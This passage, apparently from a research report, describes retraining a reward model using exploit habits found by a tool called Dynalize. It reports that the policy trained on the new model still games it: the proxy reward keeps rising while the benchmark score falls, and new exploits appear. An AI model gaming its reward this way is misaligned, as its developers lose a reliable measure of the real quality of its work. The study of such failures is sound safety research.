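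Repairing the reward model didn't make long runs safe either. Baldo and colleagues used the habits that Dynalize had found to build about 15,000 new comparisons, then trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. It predicted preferences with 78.6% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the old one. When they trained the policy on it without penalties, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. In a run with the new reward model, Dynalize found mostly different habits from before. A step budget measured with one reward model may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even when the replacement fixes every exploit the developers know about.
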